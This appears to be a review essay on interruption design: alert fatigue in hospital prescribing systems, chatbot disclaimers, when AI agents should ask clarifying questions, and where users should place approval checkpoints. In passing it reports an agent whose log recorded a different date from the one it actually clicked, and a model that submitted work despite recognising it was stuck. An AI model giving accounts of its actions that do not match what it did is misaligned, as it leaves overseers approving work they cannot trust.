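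*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance did not fall over the years, as it should have if habituation were the main cause of overrides. Clinicians accepted about 96% of the alerts when the patient had not taken such a drug before and 40% when the patient had, so they were evidently taking the patient's history into account. The alert was also fairly rare, at 2,361 instances in five years, which may have kept clinicians from getting used to it.

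### Why accurate alerts are mostly false alarms

An alert can detect most hazards and still be wrong most of the time it appears. Suppose it checks 10,000 orders, of which 1% are hazardous, and flags 90% of the hazardous orders and 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 90 of the 100 hazardous orders and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alerts would be correct.

A clinician who followed every correct alert and overrode every false one would therefore override 85% of alerts, which is well within the range that Poly and colleagues found.

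The rarer the hazard, the worse the problem becomes. The table assumes that the alert always catches 90% of hazards:

| Share of orders that are hazardous | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 10,000 orders | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 509 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 109 | 8% |

Catching more hazards barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If 1% of orders are hazardous and the false-alarm rate is 5%, even a system that catches 99% of hazards will be correct in only 17% of its alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% triples that share, because nearly all orders are safe.

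False alarms can lead people to miss real dangers. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who see enough false alerts can start to override alerts automatically, including those that could have prevented harm.

### Do alerts prevent errors?

Alerts do seem to improve prescribing, despite the overrides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found a benefit. The more rigorous designs gave weaker support. Eight of 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of these found improvements, such as fewer falls or shorter stays. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria.

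An alert that clinicians override nine times in ten can still be worthwhile if the tenth prevents a serious error, but it might prevent more errors with fewer false alarms. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested this by limiting alerts to drug combinations that matter in intensive care. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* (2024) reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, and HPN Online's *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that they also spent less time in intensive care. Only five of the units had drug combination alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts with that of introducing good ones.

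The evidence is less clear on whether an alert has to interrupt to work. In Bell and colleagues' review, all four studies that used only passive alerts, which need no response, found better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found clinicians much more responsive to interruptive alerts than to passive ones. Postponing an interruptive alert saved them no time, partly because the alert came back. The study suggests showing it at most two or three times per visit.

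*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared two versions of an alert about treating sinus infections, a visible pop-up and a silent one that ran in the background. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% of patients with the silent version to 30% with the pop-up. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond, so the change was large for such a short interruption. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have contributed.

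Forcing people to comply can cause harm. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that almost completely prevented clinicians from ordering a particular antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. The alert changed prescribing, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others stopped receiving warfarin by mistake, so the trial ended early.

Researchers have paid less attention to an alert's place in the prescribing process. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists some alerts that fire at the wrong step. One reminds physicians to review a new patient's home medicines, but it also appears when they open the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The obvious solution would be to show the alert later. Trials that move an otherwise identical alert and count the resulting errors appear to be lacking,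 so hospitals have better evidence on which alerts to show than on when to show them.

### Repeated disclaimers in chatbots

Many chatbots routinely add that they can make mistakes or that the user should consult a professional. Very few studies have examined what happens when people see such a message hundreds of times. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have tracked responses to a chatbot's safety warning over weeks, as Vance and colleagues did with phone permissions.

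*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that people may become habituated to disclaimers because the same standard one accompanies many kinds of answer. It also suggests that some people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more, in which case repeating it could do harm even among people who still read it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulation by language models, cites research on habituation to computer security warnings. The barking-dog alert that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested reduced manipulation within one session, but that result doesn't show whether people would still heed it after a month.

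Longer studies are feasible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to AI models that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. At first, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 percentage points more engaging than the others, but the appeal faded with exposure. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. The study observed habituation to relationship-seeking behavior rather than to warnings, but researchers could use the same method to measure how quickly people stop responding to a disclaimer.

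### How often should an AI system warn?

No study gives a safe number of warnings per day. The phone experiment suggests the number may be small, because fewer than five warnings a day weakened the response considerably in three weeks.

Suppose an assistant checks each clause of a contract as accurately as the alert in the example above, and 1% of clauses contain a serious mistake. It would give three or four warnings in a 60-clause contract. A user who drafts two such contracts a day would see about seven warnings, six of them false alarms. Each warning would seem reasonable by itself, since a 15% chance of a serious mistake is worth a few seconds' attention. But each false alarm makes the user less likely to heed the next warning. Steyvers and Mayer's simulated user, for example, would be only 17% likely to follow advice after five needless messages in a row.

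The assistant could warn only when it is more confident, but it would then miss some mistakes. If it caught 70% of them instead of 90%, it would still prevent more harm if users heeded its warnings at least 29% more often, for instance 71% of the time instead of 55%. The gap between the two designs in the phone experiment was larger than that, although it came from varying the warning's appearance, not from reducing false alarms. The assistant could put less certain findings in a list that the user reads before sending the contract.

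A general disclaimer is probably the worst use of the user's attention. It appears whether or not there is a hazard, so it can't help the user tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. An assistant should instead say which figure it is unsure of, and give no warning when it has no particular doubt. If a user has considered a warning and rejected it, the assistant should repeat it only if the facts change.

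Developers can estimate much of this before interrupting anyone. The silent version of the sinusitis alert fired 3,137 times without any clinician seeing it. An AI company could also run a new warning silently, count how often it would have appeared, and have experts check a sample to see how often it would have been right.

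## When should an assistant ask a clarifying question?

A clarifying question interrupts the user, as a warning does, but the assistant also needs the answer for its own work. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a supply contract and forgets to mention the liability cap. If the agent asks at once, it may request a figure it would have found two minutes later in the user's emails. If it guesses $100,000 and asks only after drafting the insurance clauses around that guess, it may have to rewrite them. Most of the evidence on when to ask comes from experiments with AI agents, but in nearly all of them a program plays the user.

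An agent may not know at the start what it needs to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential details in programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had nothing but the written task. For example, one request referred to an "overall" rating, and only someone who had opened the database would know that it had seven similar rating columns. The drop was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot by reading them. An assistant should therefore ask about a contradiction immediately, but it may have to start work before it can find other gaps.

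### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the agreed cap is $100,000 and a 30% chance that it is $1 million, and a wrong cap would cost $500 to fix. If it picks the more likely figure, the expected loss is 0.3 × $500, or $150. A reliable answer removes that loss, so the question is worth asking if the interruption costs the user less than $150. But if the agent has an 80% chance of finding the figure in the emails anyway, asking now is worth only a fifth as much, or $30.

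Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, add a limit on what an answer can be worth later in the work:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the commitment, the share of the work already based on a guess about the missing detail. If the agent has committed 40% of the work, an answer that was worth $150 at the start is now worth at most $90. It may be worth less, because fitting the new figure into the existing draft also takes effort.

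The formula has two weaknesses. Gulati and colleagues define C as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Taken literally, this would make an answer worthless after a single action that depended on it, so C makes more sense as a share of the whole job. The formula also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft. It is therefore more useful for predicting which answers lose their value fastest than for calculating how much value they lose.

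A missing goal, such as what kind of report the user wants, affects nearly every step, so the value of learning it should fall quickly as the agent works. A missing input, such as the location of a file, affects only the steps that use the file, and the agent may find it without asking. Gulati and colleagues also considered missing constraints, such as a spending limit, and missing context, such as which team the user means by "the team". They expected the value of learning missing context to fall quickly, as with goals. An agent may break a constraint before noticing that it was missing, so they expected learning about one late to be disruptive.

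### Supplying the answer at five points

Gulati and colleagues tested these predictions on 84 of the 285 task variants from *LHAW*. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built these variants by deleting details from complete instructions and running agents to see whether they could complete the tasks without those details. The 84 variants come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software).

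Agents tried each task with complete instructions, with incomplete ones, and with incomplete ones plus a later message that supplied the missing detail. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with complete instructions. It read like an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no way to ask questions, so the experiment measured how much an answer helped, regardless of whether an agent would have asked for it.

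Three models tried every task, and a fourth tried only those from MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, this made 6,048 runs. The table gives the share of cases, each a pairing of one task with one model, in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded:

| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas:** goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
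| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **TheAgentCompany:** goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro:** goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
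| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% three-quarters of the benefit was lost. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without further help all the models produced a format meant for programs. When they learned the right format at 10%, they used it from the beginning. When they learned it at 50%, two of the three had to discard several actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

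The benefit of learning a missing input also shrank, but it started lower and fell more gradually. In a task that didn't say which table held the customer records, agents listed the tables and eventually found the right one. The MCP-Atlas results show little about when to clarify a missing constraint, because agents did no better with complete instructions than without the constraint. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, so the timing of clarification could make little difference.

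### Is a late answer worse than none?

The results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the abstract's claim that supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint makes agents do worse than never supplying it. The table allows 22 comparisons between an answer at 70% or 90% of the run and no answer. Agents did better with the late answer in 12 of them, equally well in four and worse in six. They did better with it in all eight comparisons on SWE-Bench Pro. When the goal was missing on that benchmark, agents succeeded in 71% of cases with an answer at 90% of the run and in 46% with none.

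The largest fall, from 0.60 to 0.40, is for missing context on MCP-Atlas, but it is based on only five cases, so a single failure could account for it. A fall from 0.33 to 0.25 for missing inputs on the same benchmark is about two cases in 28.

The SWE-Bench Pro results don't clearly support late answers either. In some tasks, the model needed only one action when given complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at that first action and none was late. Small samples also produced odd results, such as agents doing better with an answer at 10% than with complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues suggest that a separate message may stand out more than the same detail in a long instruction.

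A late answer can do harm, but it probably helps more often than it hurts if the agent can still revise its work. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they tried to rescale the figures they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, an answer given 90% of the way through the run still provided about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing the goal from the start, perhaps because an agent can easily change code it has already written. These results don't show that a late question is worth the interruption, because providing the answers in the experiment placed no burden on anyone.

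Delay also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in runs with complete instructions rose from none at 10% to 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on wasted work, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

They also argue that the best time to ask depends mainly on the task, because different models tended to succeed on the same tasks at the same points. The correlations between models were strong on TheAgentCompany, but results would also correlate if some tasks were harder than others regardless of when the answer came.

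The results suggest that an agent drafting a contract should confirm what kind of contract the user wants before writing anything. It can look for last year's price list by itself for a while, but should ask for it before drafting clauses that depend on the prices.

### When models ask, and how often

In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions and told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time, but the early deadline for clarifying goals comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, an early answer about the goal was no better than a late one.

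GPT-5.2 asked clarifying questions more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed 3% of tasks, compared with 11% for Sonnet. Its questions may have been worse, or it may have been worse at the tasks for other reasons.

These rates can change with the instructions a model receives. When Pu, Lee and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark with different instructions, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the user. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the executive description, it asked fewer than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the improvement that questions brought. A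 line about the user's situation is therefore an easy way to reduce interruptions, though the agent has to know that situation.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 on tasks that were each missing three to five pieces of information. When given complete information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to detect what was missing and ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

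Part of this collapse comes from the study's design. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not guess and counted a task as solved only if the agent closed all of them. An agent that finds each of four gaps with 61% probability finds all four only about 14% of the time.

HiL-Bench also penalises needless questions. Its score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps that an agent resolves (R) with the share of its questions that are relevant (P), as 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has an R of 80% and a P of 8%, and scores 14.5%. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026) reports another agent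 trained to judge when a question is worth asking, which asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions.

Newer models still ask rarely in some settings. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions across the benchmark, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. On long coding tasks, *SWE-Journey* (2026) found that most models asked for the user's input on fewer than 20% of turns. These results don't show how far into the work the models asked, so it isn't clear whether newer models have better timing.

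### Fewer questions or better ones?

A designer could cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on customer service and shopping tasks. They counted each question as one unit of attention, and added up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. Another AI model decided how much to add in each case.

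Limits of one, two and three questions cut this attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. The limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%.

The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from each question. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and improved its score by 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and improved its score by 31.9. A single limit for all models would therefore prevent the better model from asking useful questions. When three points of task score were deducted per unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

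Zhang and colleagues then had agents check each proposed question against a record of everything the user had said. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the task score only slightly. Checking questions without the record made the results worse. In the contract example, the agent should search its conversation with the user before asking which liability cap they agreed on.

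### Several agents and one person

Someone who runs several agents may get questions from all of them at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which each agent's task lacks one fact. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and carry on until the person answers. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Every period of delay, search, question and answer carries a penalty.

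A failed search makes the next one less promising, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The top line of the fraction is the probability that the fact is in the records, escapes k searches and turns up in the next. The bottom line is the probability that k searches all fail, whether because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chances are:

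| Failed searches so far | Calculation | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.15 / 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.075 / 0.55 | 0.14 |

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time. If the agent has submitted a question and has no other work, a successful search avoids a penalty of 3, which is 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. While the person is away, the agent should keep searching as long as 3 × q(k) is more than 0.1, which holds until five searches have failed.

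The penalty for asking a question determines how soon the agent should ask. In this example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three failed searches if the penalty is 8. An agent should therefore search for longer before interrupting someone who is concentrating than before asking someone who has just finished a task.

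### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to put off its question, but the model often gives the opposite result. Suppose that submitting a question also costs 1, the fact is in the records with a probability of 50%, and a single search settles whether it is there. The expected total costs are then:

| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
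|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, since it would otherwise just wait for an answer. An agent with other work should ask first, because it can do that work while the person answers but not while it searches. If the contract agent still has to draft the delivery clauses, it should ask about the liability cap and draft those clauses while it waits.

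The gain here is only 0.05, yet achieving it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The gain would disappear if the penalty for submitting a question were slightly higher than Wang and colleagues assume in this example. Their result depends on the penalty for an interruption, which they chose rather than measured.

### Which question should the person answer first?

When several agents have questions for one person, the best order for showing them can depend on what all the agents need. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own task always gives the best order. In their example, delaying task A carries a penalty of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. For task B, the penalty is 1 and the chance is 10%.

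If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, since delaying it does more harm. If there is also a task C, whose fact only the person can supply, answering B first gives the lower loss, 7.36 compared with 7.65, because agent A will probably find its own fact in the meantime and leave the person free to answer C next. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score that ranked A above B when there were two tasks would be wrong when there are three.

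Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. Their policy calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person, then adds up these delays when choosing each agent's action. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait for answers, the agent whose question comes second waits two extra periods on average.

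In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It saved 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once before asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. But it saved only 1.1% compared with a policy that timed each agent's questions well and ignored the other agents. This saving grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks. Someone with three or four agents would therefore get most of the benefit from better timing within each task, without coordinating the agents.

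Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with language models that chose suppliers, using a script to play the person. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11.2% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, though the savings varied widely between the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing if the person was always available.

In this model, an agent never acts on a guess. Gulati and colleagues' experiment studies agents that do, but it includes neither a busy person nor other agents. In practice, an agent can guess, search, ask or work on something else, and neither study compares all four. In the model, the person also answers one question at a time, whereas people often answer several in one sitting. In that case, agents should have their questions ready for when the person next checks in, which would also reduce the number of separate interruptions.

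### What does being asked cost the user?

The simulated users in these experiments answer immediately and have no other work to resume. Wang and colleagues apply the same penalty to a question whether it reaches someone between tasks or in the middle of a sentence. Pu, Lee and colleagues cite the disruption of switching tasks as a reason to ask users fewer questions, but leave measuring it to future work.

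Simulated users can also give unrealistic answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one question. Checking that question against the conversation record raised the task score by 11.7 points with users who revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points with more forthcoming users.

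Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to compare pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the judgements that weren't ties. Questions that weren't worth asking made a conversation tiring, while the length of the questions hardly mattered. But the annotators were reading other people's simulated conversations rather than being interrupted themselves.

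Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person got three answers, two of which broke one of the task's requirements. For instance, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would arrive a week too late.

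People rated the extra effort from the questions low, at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they felt better understood and more satisfied. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that several other ways of slowing people down in a chat, including a timed lockout, increased their reported workload. Short, relevant questions may therefore be unusually easy to accept.

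The questions had a less obvious cost:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions checked the result less and accepted more mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed something with the assistant, they consider it settled.

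The questions also made the answers fit people's preferences better, while people who got no questions received randomly chosen options. That could explain part of the higher acceptance, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The decisions also had no real consequences, so people might check more carefully when buying a lock with their own money.

A clarifying question can prevent one mistake but make the user more likely to overlook another. If an assistant asks whether the supplier or the buyer should arrange insurance, the user may pay less attention to the insurance clause. The assistant should check that clause against the user's other requirements itself and tell the user which requirements it has checked.

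The experiment didn't measure how much a question disrupts someone who is busy with something else. Its participants had no other task, and the questions always came before the answer. To measure the disruption, researchers would have to give people real work, have an agent ask the same question at different moments, and record both the agent's result and how well people resumed their work.

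## When should an agent stop for approval?

An agent that asks for approval has already chosen its next action, unlike one that asks a clarifying question because it needs more information. Suppose an agent prepares a supply contract in eight steps, from finding last year's price list to emailing the contract to the supplier. The user could approve every step, check only the result, or have the agent stop at a few checkpoints. Approving every step catches a wrong price list immediately but requires eight stops. Checking only the result requires one stop, but by then the wrong prices are throughout the contract and the supplier has a copy.

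Most of the evidence on this choice comes from AI agents. It consists mainly of one experiment with a simulated agent, a public collection of coding sessions, and figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they measured.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When an agent finished, people checked whether the final screen showed what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by inspecting the steps in order from the beginning. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and the agent redid that step and everything after it. People checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and made a correction in 33.

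Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no more appealing, and one would rather have done the task by hand. ChatGPT Agent, one of the agents, let users take control of its screen while it worked, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to check.

People also missed mistakes. In three trials with a cooking game, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first error, partly because they had expected the agent to fix it later. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one case the log recorded a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9, so a user who read only the log would have approved the wrong date.

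### The expected time of a checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the time a task takes. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. If every step has the same probability p of being right and takes the same time to check or redo, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + p^(j − i) V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) (1 − p) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

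The sum runs over every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first mistake could occur. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Time to confirm whether the work at a checkpoint is right |
| d | Time to inspect one step during diagnosis |
| f | Time to tell the agent how to fix a mistake |
| r | Time for the agent to redo one step |
| V(j) | Expected time from step j to the end, with the best choice of later checkpoints |

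The first term is the confirmation, which the user makes in every case. The second covers the case where all the steps since the last checkpoint are right and only the rest of the task remains. The third covers the cases where something went wrong, each weighted by its probability.

For example, suppose the user last checked the contract after step 4 and checks again after step 8, and the first mistake is in step 6. The user confirms that something is wrong (c), inspects steps 5 and 6 (2d) and explains the correction (f). The agent then redoes steps 6, 7 and 8 (3r). The last term is V(5) rather than V(8) because the agent might get the redone steps wrong again, so the user has to check them.

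The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes equally long under any schedule.

### A task with two steps

With only two steps, the user can either check after each one or check once at the end. Let c, d, f and r all be 1. Solving the formula for each policy gives these expected times:

Check after each step: (8 − 6p) / p

Check only at the end: (9 − 7p − p²) / p

The two are equal when p² + p = 1, which gives a p of about 0.618. Checking after the first step therefore saves time if each step succeeds less than about 62% of the time.

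| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 62% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 2.1 |

If the first step is wrong, the early check saves one unit of time because the agent hasn't yet built a second step on it. If both steps are right, the check wastes one unit. If only the second step is wrong, the check makes no difference, because it takes one unit but saves the user from spending another to inspect the first step again later. The early check is therefore worthwhile when the first step is more likely to be wrong than both steps are to be right, that is, when 1 − p is greater than p².

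The threshold depends heavily on how long the agent takes to redo its work. If redoing a step takes ten times as long as checking it, an early check saves the time of ten checks when the first step is wrong. Checking early is then worthwhile until each step succeeds about 92% of the time.

### Placing checkpoints in a longer task

A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, since the user could check or not check after each of the first 15 steps. Zhou and colleagues find the best one with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its smaller parts first and storing the answers. The program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each step, it calculates which next checkpoint gives the lowest expected time, using the values of V already stored for later steps. It has to evaluate only 136 combinations of a starting step and a next checkpoint.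 If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

Each step can have its own probability of success and its own times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing. In one simulation, the first five of 16 steps succeeded 90% of the time, the next four 75% and the last seven 95%. The program put its checkpoints closest together among the four least reliable steps. In general, checkpoints should be further apart when confirming takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing or redoing takes longer.

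Zhou and colleagues also varied the reliability of all the steps together in a 16-step image-editing task. At success rates of 70% per step or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

When all the steps are alike, the number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact position. Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedule with ones that placed checkpoints at random. Random schedules with very few or very many checkpoints took much longer, but the best random schedules were only slightly slower.

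### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

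The benefit of checkpoints depended on when the agent went wrong. They reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. An agent should therefore get an early check on work that many later steps depend on, such as the price list in the contract.

The simulated agent was right 87.5% to 93% of the time at each step, so only about a third of runs would have been free of mistakes. Zhou and colleagues took these rates from agents that are now outdated. Models from early 2026 solved most of the tasks in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark when they had complete information. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 85% of 16-step tasks without a mistake, and by the formula, there is no reason to check those tasks before the end. But people give better agents longer tasks.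 The same agent would make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step tasks, so checkpoints could save time again.

The comparison also favoured checkpoints because every pair of trials included a mistake. When there is no mistake, a checkpoint only adds time. People could also recognise the mistakes, such as the wrong ingredient in a pot. A user may not be able to tell at a glance whether an indemnity clause is wrong, yet the formula assumes that once the user approves a step, that step and all earlier ones are right.

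A more important limitation for interruption science is that the participants had nothing else to do. Between checks, they watched a screen showing that the agent was working. This may be why 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow. Someone answering email would have had to leave it at each checkpoint and find their place again afterwards, and the formula doesn't include the time either takes.

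Most of the time saved came from the agent redoing less work. Checkpoints cut the time people spent on diagnosis by 17%, from about 22 seconds per task, which saved them only about four seconds, and they spent more time on confirmations. For a user who does something else while the agent runs, a task with checkpoints may therefore finish sooner but take more of the user's attention.

### Actions that nobody can undo

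The formula measures a mistake by the time it takes to fix, so it doesn't work for actions that nobody can reverse. If the agent emails the wrong contract to a supplier, it can send a correction, but the supplier may already have read the first version. Paying the wrong account and deleting the only copy of a file are similar. A check after such an action is too late to prevent the harm, whether it comes one step later or at the end of the task.

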